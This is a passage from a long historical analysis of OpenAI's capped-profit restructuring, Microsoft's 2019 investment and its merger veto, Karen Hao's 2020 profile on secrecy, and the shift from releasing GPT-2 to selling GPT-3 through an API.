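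OpenAI's cap, by contrast, left investors nothing above the limit. The two schemes are hard to compare exactly because one counts annual profits and the other counts everything an investor has ever received. But OpenAI's terms were much stricter for a company that became as rich as OpenAI hoped to be. The researchers worried that investors would prefer competitors that had not signed, and wanted companies always to have a reason to earn more. OpenAI's investors would lose that reason once they reached their limit.

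O'Keefe and colleagues expected the Windfall Clause to draw the same complaint as the cap, that no company would ever earn enough to owe anything. They replied that the clause was designed for unlikely cases and that other policies should deal with the rest. They even treated the small chance as an advantage. If a company had a 1% chance of reaching the profits in their example, they estimated that signing would cost it about $649 million in today's terms, which they thought directors could lawfully accept. They also expected some people to dismiss a company that signed as indulging in "hype and bluster".

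The proposal addressed what would happen to the money more fully than OpenAI had. The full report outlined three ways to distribute it and called for safeguards against improper influence, but mostly did not address who should control the technology. *Thoughts on the OpenAI Strategy*, the 2021 essay that raised concerns about the power of OpenAI's leaders, said the 100x cap "would basically count" as a windfall clause. Its author wanted nonprofits and academics to work out what a company should do with that much money, and suspected that any precise plan from OpenAI would upset powerful people.

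O'Keefe and colleagues also warned that companies had to make such promises early, because a company with a clear prospect of enormous profits would find the clause more expensive and be less likely to sign it. OpenAI set its cap early, when many people thought the limit would never matter and agreeing to it cost investors little. The cap would be harder to keep once investors began to expect profits on that scale, and OpenAI eventually dropped it.

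## Microsoft's billion dollars and the charge of corporate capture, July to December 2019

On 22 July 2019, a little over four months after announcing OpenAI LP, OpenAI said that Microsoft was investing $1 billion. Critics who had warned in March that some investor might one day put pressure on OpenAI could now name one. Microsoft was among the large technology companies to which OpenAI's founders had wanted to offer an alternative. Bass (2019), in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*, called the deal an "about-face of sorts", because some AI researchers had seen OpenAI as a counterbalance to companies that were using their computing power and data to leap ahead.

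OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company, already existed and had other investors when Microsoft invested in it. Some later summaries wrongly say that Microsoft's deal turned OpenAI into a capped-profit company. Tech Brew made this mistake in 2026, though it had covered the change when OpenAI announced it in March 2019.

### What Microsoft got

Sam Altman spent about 30 days negotiating the contract and signed it in early July, according to a New York Times article reprinted as The Sunday Guardian's *With $1 billion from Microsoft*. The companies did not disclose the exact terms, but their announcements and their answers to journalists gave an outline:

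- The money went to OpenAI LP. Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's chairman, described Microsoft's stake as "significant but not majority".
- Microsoft could appoint one director to the board of OpenAI Nonprofit. It had not yet done so.
- OpenAI would move its work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and the two companies would develop supercomputers there together.
- Microsoft would be the "preferred partner" for selling OpenAI's technology, as long as that technology fell short of AGI.
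- Microsoft's returns had a cap. It was not part of the first round of investors, who had the 100x cap, and OpenAI declined to say what Microsoft's number was.

Brockman gave Kahn (2019) the details of the stake and the board seat for *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, a Fortune article published two days after the announcement. Kahn described Azure as OpenAI's "preferred platform", but OpenAI (2019) had used a stronger term, calling Microsoft its "exclusive cloud provider". The difference matters because OpenAI had until then spent millions of dollars renting chips from several companies, including Google and Amazon, and would now depend on one supplier, which was also its largest known investor.

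Much of the investment would also return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Altman said in October that the billion was "cash", not Azure credit, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told the New York Times that Microsoft might pay it out over a decade or more. Journalists disagreed about how much would come back. Kahn wrote that some of it might, the Financial Times expected "much" of OpenAI's money to go to Microsoft, and The Next Web's *The AI community's reaction to Microsoft's $1bn investment in OpenAI is priceless* said Microsoft expected to get all of it back.

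OpenAI's spending on Azure made the deal cheaper for Microsoft than it looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI spent $700 million of the billion on Azure, and that the service cost Microsoft $400 million to provide. Microsoft would have given up $700 million (the $300 million that didn't come back plus the $400 million cost of the service), but its stake would reflect an investment of $1 billion. If its returns were capped at a multiple of the full billion, the cap would also allow a higher return on the money Microsoft gave up than the stated multiple suggested.

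### From profit motive to corporate capture

Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known criticism of that summer. He told Kahn that people who believed Elon Musk and Altman had created a nonprofit for the good of mankind "were fooling themselves", and called OpenAI "this weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

Other writers soon quoted the remark to make different points. In October Vanian cited it as an example of critics who thought OpenAI exaggerated its technology, but Recht had not been talking about that. The data scientist Vicki Boykis came closer to his meaning when she used it to suggest that Musk had never really feared AI. Recht was attacking the founders' motives, which he thought had been wrong from the start. If he was right, OpenAI never had a sincere mission for Microsoft to corrupt. The remark therefore does little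 to support the charge of corporate capture, although writers often cite it alongside that charge. It is also hard to test, because the same people can be both vain and sincere about their mission.

The AI researcher Stephen Merity objected more specifically. In a tweet that The Next Web reprinted, he wrote that OpenAI was going to "license closed tech through a third party" by dividing its technology into pre-AGI and post-AGI. Everything OpenAI had built by July 2019, and anything it was likely to build soon, was pre-AGI, so Microsoft could hope to sell all of it. The technology withheld from Microsoft did not yet exist and might never exist.

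Microsoft seems to have taken a similar view of the AGI clause. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, reported that its executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019. But the clause mattered more than Merity's objection implies, because it let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's access to new technology by deciding that OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, Microsoft later held up OpenAI's restructuring to get the clause removed. Willison (2026) traced OpenAI's public wording about AGI from the July 2019 announcement onwards and found that the clause appeared to end in April 2026.

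By the autumn, critics were saying that Microsoft effectively owned OpenAI. Boykis (2019), in *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube*, wrote that the investment had in effect made the nonprofit "an arm of Microsoft". She doubted that OpenAI could refuse what Microsoft wanted, because "when you expect returns, you can get companies to do all sorts of things". Microsoft had just won a $10 billion cloud contract from the US Department of Defense, and she imagined OpenAI doing military work, or announcing more and more eye-catching results to keep its investor happy. She thought Microsoft would benefit even without giving orders, because impressive research would attract customers to Azure and improve Microsoft's public image. She admitted that perhaps none of this would happen.

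The published terms did not support calling OpenAI an "arm" of Microsoft. Microsoft held a minority stake and could choose one director of the nonprofit. The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*, a reprint of the Financial Times report, contrasted the deal with Google's outright purchase of DeepMind in 2014. According to the article, Microsoft would stay "more at arm's length", and OpenAI's board would still decide what to research and how to use the results.

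However, the CMA, the British competition authority, later concluded that Microsoft had acquired "material influence" over OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since then. Material influence is a lower level of control than "de facto control", which the inquiry was examining. So Boykis exaggerated Microsoft's position, but she was closer to the truth than someone who looked only at its share of the board.

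Evidence from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also suggests that Microsoft's role went beyond supplying money and computers. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reported that Microsoft had obtained a right to take part in "major decisions" affecting how OpenAI commercialised its technology, though this right may come from a later agreement than the 2019 one.

In his newsletter Thoughts in Between, Matthew Clifford recommended Merity's criticism but said he was sympathetic to both sides. He pointed out that OpenAI was raising the money specifically to avoid having to develop a commercial product. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Microsoft invests 1b$ in OpenAI* (2019), guessed that Microsoft cared more about Azure sales and early access to technology than about financial returns, and thought OpenAI was "trying to give the appearance" that the nonprofit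 board was still in charge.

Musk, who had left the board the year before, apparently did not complain to Microsoft about the 2019 deal. Nadella testified in 2026 that Musk had his phone number and had never contacted him to object, GeekWire reported.

### Why Microsoft wanted the deal

Recht was also puzzled about why Microsoft needed OpenAI. He told Kahn that the company already ran Microsoft Research, a long-established and highly regarded laboratory. Cade Metz of the New York Times suggested on Twitter that both companies were looking for "a little PR".

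Much of the answer to Recht's question is in an internal email that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019 about OpenAI and the two AI laboratories owned by Google's parent company. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. In it, Scott wrote that he had once been "highly dismissive" of laboratories that competed to produce the best game-playing system (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). He changed his mind when they used the same computing infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

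His example was BERT, a language model from Google. Microsoft had the design, but it took about six months to train its own copy of the large version because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft began, so by Scott's reckoning it had a year to put the model into its products and move on to larger ones. He could see the results in Google Search and Gmail's autocomplete. Microsoft had "very smart" machine learning people, he wrote, but its core deep learning teams were very small and their ambitions limited. He judged that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

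Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief the same day, saying it explained "why I want us to do this" and why Microsoft's infrastructure staff would then have to deliver. This suggests that Microsoft wanted a demanding customer that would force it to build better computers.

Publicity may still have been a second motive, and the published email has large redactions. In Kahn (2020), *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I.*, the Gartner analyst David Smith said the race for AGI was about looking like a leader in technology. Kahn added that this reputation helps a company sell cloud services and recruit engineers. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thought companies like Microsoft and Alphabet cared mostly about better tools for narrow tasks, such as detecting credit card fraud, whatever their researchers hoped.

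Scott's email fits this description better than it fits Altman's statement in Microsoft's press release (Microsoft, 2019) that he was excited by "how deeply Microsoft shares this vision" of safe and widely shared AGI. The readable parts of the email are about catching up with Google. They don't mention AGI or show any wish to take over OpenAI's research.

### Announcing AGI in advance

Another complaint was that OpenAI wrote about AGI as though it were certain to be built. OpenAI said that it and Microsoft would develop a platform "which will scale to AGI", with no "if" or "might", and described the finished system as "a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". The New York Times found the same "matter-of-fact language" in the agreement itself, as if AGI were another cloud service or robotic arm, and observed that Altman often talked as though AGI were inevitable.

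François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, OpenAI's main competitor, wrote on Twitter that many people in the field were confused by OpenAI's change to a for-profit company, its partnership with Microsoft and its "cult-like, beyond-parody PR". He was speaking for himself, and many people who didn't work for a competitor also thought OpenAI was overconfident. Oren Etzioni, who ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the New York Times that "we are no closer to AGI than we have ever been". Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told the Financial Times that any group with a single view of how cognition works would fail.

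OpenAI's leaders were more careful when journalists questioned them. Altman admitted that OpenAI might never reach AGI. Brockman told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "testing a hypothesis" that a neural network close to the size of the human brain could be trained to be an AGI. He thought such a network was about five orders of magnitude away, which the newspaper took to mean a computer 100,000 times more powerful than those of 2019. Brockman's wording describes OpenAI's position much better than "will scale to AGI", because it includes an assumption that could turn out to be false.

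Some of the scepticism looks weaker now. In January 2020 Recht asked whether OpenAI's researchers had "never heard of the law of diminishing returns", and OpenAI went on to build far larger and more capable models, including the ones behind ChatGPT. But the objection to the announcement does not depend on whether AGI was near. OpenAI was asking the public to accept a trade: Microsoft would profit from the technology that came first, and everyone would benefit from what came later. The announcement made this trade look safer than it was by treating the later benefits as assured.

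### Brockman's replies, and the need for more money

Kahn asked Brockman whether selling technology through Microsoft contradicted OpenAI's founding philosophy. Brockman said it did not, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He said OpenAI would license technology to pay for its work on AGI, and if licensing a particular technology went against the mission, "we won't do it".

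This was a good answer to anyone who thought Microsoft had bought the right to everything OpenAI made. On Brockman's account, Microsoft had bought the first chance to license OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI would decide whether to license it. In its announcement, OpenAI also argued that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that doing so "would mean changing our focus". By licensing technology to Microsoft, OpenAI could leave the selling to a company that already knew how to sell software.

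But the option to refuse Microsoft a licence was useful only if OpenAI could do without Microsoft's money. OpenAI had just explained that it needed a great deal of money and did not want to earn it from its own products. That left licensing, for which Microsoft was the preferred partner, and further investment, for which Microsoft was an obvious candidate. OpenAI could easily have refused one licence, but it would have been harder to refuse several and then ask Microsoft for another billion dollars. In 2020 OpenAI licensed a major model, GPT-3, exclusively to Microsoft.

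In August 2019 Brockman made a broader case to the journalist Karen Hao for her profile of OpenAI, published the following February. He argued that investors who were aligned with the mission strengthened it. This made some sense, since OpenAI could turn away investors who wanted quick profits, and one who accepted a cap and no ownership of AGI had at least agreed to unusual terms. But the more money OpenAI needed, the fewer investors it could choose from, and the less it could question whether their motives were aligned with the mission.

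On 3 October, at TechCrunch's Disrupt conference in San Francisco, Altman said OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Vanian compared this with United Way, a charity that says it raises $4.6 billion a year. Microsoft's billion was less than a quarter of that, and Microsoft might take a decade to pay it.

Microsoft's total investment later reached $13 billion, including $10 billion in 2023, according to GeekWire's report of the 2026 testimony. Donors were unlikely to give that much, which supported the case for a company with investors. But relying on investors also meant that OpenAI would have to keep them willing to pay.

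### The merger provision

The most serious objection to the deal came from inside OpenAI, and the public did not know about it in 2019. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and later co-founded its rival Anthropic, had argued for the Charter's merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described what happened to the clause in a 2026 investigation for The New Yorker, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* on his blog, thezvi.

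While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

According to The New Yorker, Altman said there was no such provision when Amodei raised it with him. Amodei then showed him the passage and read it out, and in the end he made a colleague confirm that it was there. Altman told the magazine that he did not remember this.

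Amodei now runs a competitor and has been in conflict with Altman for years, so his version of the conversation should be treated with some caution. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book *Empire of AI*, had already reported that he was alarmed by Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal". This supports the claim that the deal divided them, though the chapter doesn't mention the merger provision. Altman's reported answer was that he didn't remember the argument, which doesn't contradict the claim that Microsoft had such power.

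The damage the provision did depends on what merge-and-assist required. OpenAI could have stopped competing with another laboratory and helped it without merging, for example by sharing research or lending staff. Microsoft's veto would not obviously have prevented that, so "eighty per cent" may be too high. But a merger was the most complete way to keep the promise, and in March OpenAI had said it was willing to merge even if its investors then received little or nothing. That statement meant much less once Microsoft, the largest known investor, could veto a merger.

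The veto also mattered because one of the most likely candidates for the other project in 2019 was DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company. Microsoft was investing in OpenAI because it feared falling further behind Google, and it would have had a strong commercial reason to block a merger that gave OpenAI's people and research to its rival.

In 2019, public critics worried mostly that Microsoft would push OpenAI to make products, though they had to guess how. According to Amodei, Microsoft already had a written power over one of the Charter's central safety promises. The press release of 22 July did not mention this power, and said the Charter "describes the principles that guide" OpenAI.

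## The February 2020 profile and the charge of secrecy

Most critics in 2019 had to judge OpenAI by its announcements and its answers to journalists. On 17 February 2020 MIT Technology Review published *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), a long profile based on three days in OpenAI's office, nearly three dozen interviews and some internal documents. Hao interviewed current and former employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. Many of the current and former employees asked her not to name them, because they did not have permission to talk or feared retaliation.

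Hao argued that OpenAI did not operate the way it publicly claimed to. In her account, "fierce competitiveness and mounting pressure for ever more funding" had eroded its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration.

Critics of the capped-profit company had mostly warned about what investors might later do to OpenAI. Hao reported that OpenAI had already changed, and that the change began before it had any investors. In 2017, Greg Brockman and a few colleagues were drafting an internal plan for reaching AGI when they noticed that the computing power used for the field's leading results was doubling every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold a year. They concluded that a nonprofit could not afford to keep up.

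### The evidence for secrecy

Hao's best evidence concerned an OpenAI team that was testing how far existing methods would improve with more data and computing power. She reported that OpenAI hid the team's results for about six months because it saw them as its main competitive advantage. It told employees and interns not to reveal them, and people who left signed non-disclosure agreements. The team published a paper in January 2020, a month after other researchers had published similar results.

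Secrecy for competitive advantage was more serious than withholding GPT-2, which OpenAI had done for the kind of safety reason its Charter allowed. OpenAI had promised on its 2017 mission page not to keep information private for private benefit.

The better defence of OpenAI's secrecy is that the delay was short. Researchers often hold back results for six months while they finish a paper, although they don't usually ask departing colleagues to sign agreements about them. A weaker defence is that OpenAI's lead was not a private benefit, because the Charter said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence over AGI, but that argument would justify hiding almost any useful result.

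Hao also reported several things that she had found in documents and messages or heard from people who were there:

- OpenAI based pay partly on how well employees had absorbed the Charter. It expected fairly junior technical staff to understand and internalise it, and the most senior to hold their colleagues to it.
- It had begun a large project to train one system on images, text and other data. Interns could not attend the meeting where its leaders announced the project.
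- It wanted all interviews to go through its head of communications. When Hao refused and approached employees directly, the head of communications told them to report the contact.
- In an internal strategy document, it said that it needed the support of machine learning researchers to gain influence with governments, and should antagonise them only when it meant to.
- Sam Altman had told staff privately that OpenAI needed to make money in order to do research, and not the other way round.

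Hao's point was largely that none of this would be remarkable at an ordinary technology company. *OpenAI Under Fire*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, contrasted the secrecy with 2016, when OpenAI gave everyone full access to Gym, its set of simulated tasks for training and testing AI systems.

The profile also revealed that many employees had been uneasy about the move to a capped-profit company, and that OpenAI's leaders wrote a set of questions and answers to reassure them. One question was "Can I trust OpenAI?", and the answer began with "Yes". The employees' unease suggests that Jack Clark's public reassurance of March 2019 glossed over doubts inside the company, and it supports Alex Irpan's suspicion that the employees who tweeted about the change were not typical. But Hao did not say how many employees objected.

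### What Hao inferred

Hao also called OpenAI "obsessed with maintaining secrecy" and with protecting its image and keeping its employees loyal. Her documents show that the company managed information closely, but calling this an obsession was her own interpretation.

The religious language was also hers. She called the Charter "sacred" and wrote that Brockman recited it "like scripture", though she included his plainer explanation that he knew the lines because he had spent a long time getting the wording right. She also wrote that OpenAI's employees, more than others in the field, treated AI research "not as a job but as an identity". That may well have been true, but she had little basis for the comparison beyond what her interviewees told her.

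Hao reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, mostly as a way to bond, and that half of them thought it likely within 15 years. Irpan had written that many critics did not think OpenAI believed its own argument about AGI. The vote is some evidence that many employees did believe it, since they were voting among themselves and had no investors to impress.

Hao's most important inference was that OpenAI was short of money partly because it had chosen to try to reach AGI before anyone else. She was answering OpenAI's leaders, who said they had to earn money because they lacked wealthy donors. She argued that the same choice explained the hype and the guarded research. She contrasted OpenAI with the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that did fundamental research with money left by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. Someone who accepted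 the Charter would reply that the Allen Institute was not trying to build AGI, and so would have little say in how others built it.

Competition was the reason for hiding the results, which supports Hao's explanation. But competition and money do not explain all of OpenAI's retreat from openness. By March 2017, OpenAI had begun to qualify its promises for safety reasons, with the approval of Open Philanthropy, a donor that asked for no financial return.

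Hao wrote that OpenAI was still full of talented people who sincerely wanted to benefit humanity, and that it had time to change.

### Musk's tweets and the press

Elon Musk responded on Twitter the same day. Holmes's *Elon Musk just criticized the artificial intelligence company he helped found* quotes him as writing that OpenAI "should be more open". *Elon Musk nie ufa OpenAI w kwestii bezpieczeństwa sztucznej inteligencji*, on the Polish technology site CentrumXP, reproduced a second tweet, in which Musk said he had no control over OpenAI and "only very limited insight" into it. He added, "Confidence in Dario for safety is not high," referring to Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director. Musk also called for the regulation of all advanced AI development.

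Musk's first complaint matched Hao's evidence. The second is harder to assess, because he gave no reason for it and admitted that he knew little about what was happening at OpenAI. It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's later account of 2019, in which he fought to protect the Charter's merge-and-assist clause while OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft. If that account is right, Musk had singled out one of the people inside OpenAI who were pressing hardest for its safety commitments.

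OpenAI announced Musk's departure from its board in February 2018, two years before the profile and before it published the Charter. Holmes wrote that Musk had stepped away in February 2019, and *OpenAI Under Fire* also put his departure in 2019, so some readers may have taken Musk for a recent insider. He later sued OpenAI over its change of structure.

Other outlets made Hao's conclusion sound simpler and harsher. *OpenAI Under Fire* summarized it as OpenAI having "swapped its ideals for cash". Inverse's headline, *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism*, was similar, although the article also mentioned a lack of diversity among OpenAI's problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) was closer to the original and noted that Hao had stopped short of dismissing the mission. It added that the Charter, like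 a religious text, "can also be twisted to fit a new narrative", in this case the need for revenue.

That criticism identifies a weakness in the Charter. OpenAI could defend publishing research as a benefit to everyone, and defend hiding it as a way of staying at the cutting edge. If OpenAI can use the Charter to justify both, outsiders can't predict much about what employees will do from knowing that they are paid to uphold it.

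The Batch's own comment was milder than its summary of Hao's profile. It credited OpenAI with several important breakthroughs and said it would be happy to see employees and investors do well financially. It objected to the secrecy and the hype, arguing that other people need shared knowledge to build useful applications and that exaggerated claims can turn the public against AI. Someone could accept the capped-profit company and still think Hao had a good case.

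### A hit piece without a hit

Rao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and former president of the main American association for AI researchers, thought the profile had the tone of a hit piece but revealed nothing that justified it, though he had criticised OpenAI himself in the past. A participant in an online discussion among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI, thought he had put it well.

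In the same discussion, one reader accused Hao of betraying OpenAI after it had given her access. Another suspected that editors had made the headline and tone harsher. Readers also argued about whether to warn others against talking to her. One thought journalists would write more charitably if they lost access for writing unfair articles, while another feared that a warning would look like a personal attack and turn reporters against the whole community.

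A third reader told the group it was failing to engage with the article's strong points. The reader agreed that the tone was more accusing than the content, but thought two of the complaints were fair. The first was that people will expect a laboratory called OpenAI to be open, and most will never read the Charter to find out otherwise. The second was that OpenAI exaggerated. The reader had supported withholding GPT-2, but thought OpenAI had presented the model as too powerful to release, which was a poor way to become a trusted authority on safety. The other example was OpenAI's statement that its platform with Microsoft "will scale to AGI".

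Someone correctly replied that people made the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM's claims for its Watson system in medicine, and self-driving car companies, but accepted that this did not clear OpenAI. It does weaken Hao's explanation a little, because if the whole field exaggerates, OpenAI's exaggerations don't need an explanation specific to OpenAI.

Kambhampati's judgment was fair if a "hit" means evidence of wrongdoing or danger, since Hao had not found that OpenAI had broken the law or neglected a hazard. But it was too harsh on the reporting. Before the profile, outsiders could not have known that OpenAI had hidden results for competitive reasons or that its leaders had needed to reassure their own staff. These findings were modest, but they directly concerned the promises OpenAI had made.

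The more general audience on Slashdot, a news and discussion site for technology enthusiasts, mostly ignored the findings. The 27 comments on its post, *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World*, were largely jokes about Silicon Valley and arguments over whether AGI was possible. One commenter thought human-level AI "as far away today as it was 50 years ago". Another grouped it with Hyperloops and Mars as a source of free money for "flim flam artists". A more serious commenter asked how OpenAI could hope to control the use of AI when people in Russia or China, for example, could build it just as well. That question challenged the Charter's premise that being at the front would give OpenAI enough influence, and Hao's evidence about secrecy had little bearing on it.

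On a smaller discussion site, a reader who had been offended by the secrecy over GPT-2 said they had suspected a publicity stunt to attract investment. They had tried to keep an open mind and wait for OpenAI to prove them wrong, but after reading Hao's article they were still not sure they had been. Another reader found little new in the article. This reader thought it would be irresponsible for a laboratory to post something powerful on the internet, and that OpenAI was sensibly practising more gradual ways of sharing, perhaps before it had anything worth the trouble. That is a reasonable defence of withholding dangerous models, but it does not cover the research that OpenAI hid from its competitors.

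### What OpenAI said in public and in private

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Holmes asked it for comment. Altman addressed the profile in an email to his staff, which Hao obtained and quoted in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*.

He told them that the article was clearly bad, though not catastrophic. He accepted as fair the criticism that people's perception of OpenAI differed from the reality, but he did not think the reality was at fault. He wrote that it was good that OpenAI had adapted as it learned more about how to achieve its mission, and he counted both the restructuring and the greater confidentiality as adaptations. He advised staff to ignore the article for the moment and return to stressing OpenAI's original principles a few weeks later. He also suggested presenting the API, the paid service OpenAI was preparing, as a form of openness.

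Altman considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue, and OpenAI had already begun to investigate it. He thought Musk's tweet about Amodei was a bad thing to do but mild by Musk's standards, and he told staff that Amodei's work on safety was critical to the mission.

The email confirms more of the profile than OpenAI ever did in public. Altman complained of a leak, which he probably would not have done if the documents had been false, and he described the increased confidentiality as OpenAI's choice. He and Hao disagreed about whether the change was a betrayal or a sensible adjustment.

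Altman's defence was consistent with the March 2019 announcement, which said OpenAI might update its methods as the world changed. But people could misunderstand OpenAI partly because it still used the language of 2015. Altman proposed to correct the misunderstanding with better messaging and, as Hao pointed out, did not propose changing how OpenAI worked. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years.

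### Did OpenAI make AI more dangerous?

People worried about existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, asked a different question from Hao's. In the summer of 2020, after OpenAI published its much larger language model GPT-3, members of an online forum on the subject debated whether OpenAI's work was making a catastrophe more likely.

Some people saw secrecy as a point in OpenAI's favour. A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, wrote that the "Open" in the name no longer really fitted, and that this was an improvement. OpenAI now aimed to give everyone the benefits of AI rather than access to it, which the writer considered safer. The writer also believed that a larger share of technical staff worked on safety at OpenAI than at DeepMind, and encouraged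 people who took safety seriously to consider working at OpenAI.

Another participant thought OpenAI's effect was probably harmful, because it was trying to reach AGI as fast as possible and by a different route from its competitors, which could leave less time to solve safety problems. But this participant was impressed by the capped-profit structure and by OpenAI's caution in releasing models, and saw both as OpenAI acting against its short-term interest. Others said that building large models early at least let people see what was coming, or that it was better for a capped-profit company to reach AGI first than for an ordinary one.

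The fullest defence of the restructuring came from a commenter in an exchange about its safeguards. The commenter agreed that financial incentives were dangerous by default but judged OpenAI's protections basically adequate, after spending an hour in 2019 trying and failing to think of a better structure. The commenter also argued that OpenAI had been at some risk of becoming a regular for-profit company before March 2019, and that the new structure had greatly reduced that risk. Irpan, by contrast, had feared that one move towards profit would make the next one easier.

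The commenter worried more about self-deception than greed. A cigarette company can profit while other people get cancer, the commenter argued, but a runaway AI would also kill the people who built it, so they would have every reason to stop if they saw the danger. The other person replied that they might not see it. There might be no clear warning, and the prospect of profit could tempt a company to go slightly further while everything still looked fine.

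When asked about the capped returns, the commenter ranked them fairly low among the safeguards. In the commenter's view, the most important was that the nonprofit board controlled decisions and investors did not choose its members, as they would in a normal company. Much of the public argument in 2019 had been about whether a 100x cap was too high, so by this ranking it had focused on one of the less important protections.

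The commenter's description of the board was slightly too generous. The July 2019 deal let Microsoft, OpenAI's largest known investor, appoint one director to the board that was supposed to keep investors in check, although one director could not outvote the others.

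## GPT-3 and the warning of closed research, 2020 to 2026

Karen Hao found that OpenAI had hidden one team's results from competitors for about six months. In 2019, some critics had predicted a much bigger change. Hugh Zhang feared that the whole field would turn from open to closed, and Stephen Merity expected OpenAI to license closed technology through Microsoft.

Whether the critics were right depends on what a laboratory has to share to count as open. It can publish a paper about its results, the code that runs a model, the model's weights, or the details of how it trained the model, such as the design, the data and the amount of computing. Other researchers can learn from a paper, but without the weights they cannot run the model or check most of the results. Publishing the weights lets anyone use and alter the model, but nobody outside the laboratory can rebuild it from scratch without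 the training details.

### The full release of GPT-2

The first evidence went against the critics. On 5 November 2019, OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, with its code and weights, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported. OpenAI had been a capped-profit company for almost eight months by then, and Microsoft had announced its investment more than three months earlier. OpenAI would hardly have released the model this way if it had already decided to close its research for its investors' sake.

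During 2019, OpenAI published larger and larger versions of GPT-2, a method it called staged release. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), this left time between versions to study the risks and benefits. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported that researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72, a small difference that made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

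Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI thought was too low to rely on by itself. OpenAI still released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI gave up little by releasing the full GPT-2, since others had published larger language models since August and it had no product based on GPT-2. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had also adopted a staged release, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark responded to such doubts by saying that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. OpenAI's example was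 to withhold GPT-2, look for harm and publish the model after finding little, but it did not follow that example with GPT-3.

### GPT-3 and the API

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. OpenAI still published a paper on the model in late May 2020, giving its size, design and many training details, including the main sources of its training text. But it kept the weights and code private. TechTalks, a technology blog, saw "clear signs that OpenAI is becoming—at least in part—a product company".

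The product followed on 11 June. Customers of the OpenAI API sent text over the internet, and GPT-3, running on computers that OpenAI controlled, returned a continuation. They could steer the output by including a few examples of what they wanted. The first users included Reddit and the study-aid company Quizlet. OpenAI began with a private trial, which was free for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

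When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, fifteen months before it launched the API, it wrote that it was focusing on new technologies, "not commercial products". That described its work at the time, so the API did not break a promise, but OpenAI had given up its plan to wait for safe AGI before looking for a way to earn a return.

The contrast is sharper with July 2019, when OpenAI took Microsoft's money and argued that building a product "would mean changing our focus". Less than eleven months later, it wrote that the API had "pushed us to sharpen our focus" on general-purpose AI. The later claim may have some merit, because a tool that accepts any text needs less tailoring than most software. But OpenAI did not explain why its earlier worry no longer applied.

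In a list of questions and answers on the launch page, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models:

- The income would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used the weights. An API would bring them within reach of small businesses.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer, whereas it could not take back a model it had published.

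The second reason was true. At two bytes per parameter, a common way to store a model, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes and GPT-2 only 3. A hobbyist could run GPT-2 on a home computer, but GPT-3 needed several of the most expensive processors on the market, so most small businesses needed someone to run it for them. That justified offering an API, but not withholding the weights. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that OpenAI could offer the API and publish the source code too. If it had also published the weights, universities could have studied GPT-3 directly, but other companies could have competed with OpenAI's first product by selling access to the model.

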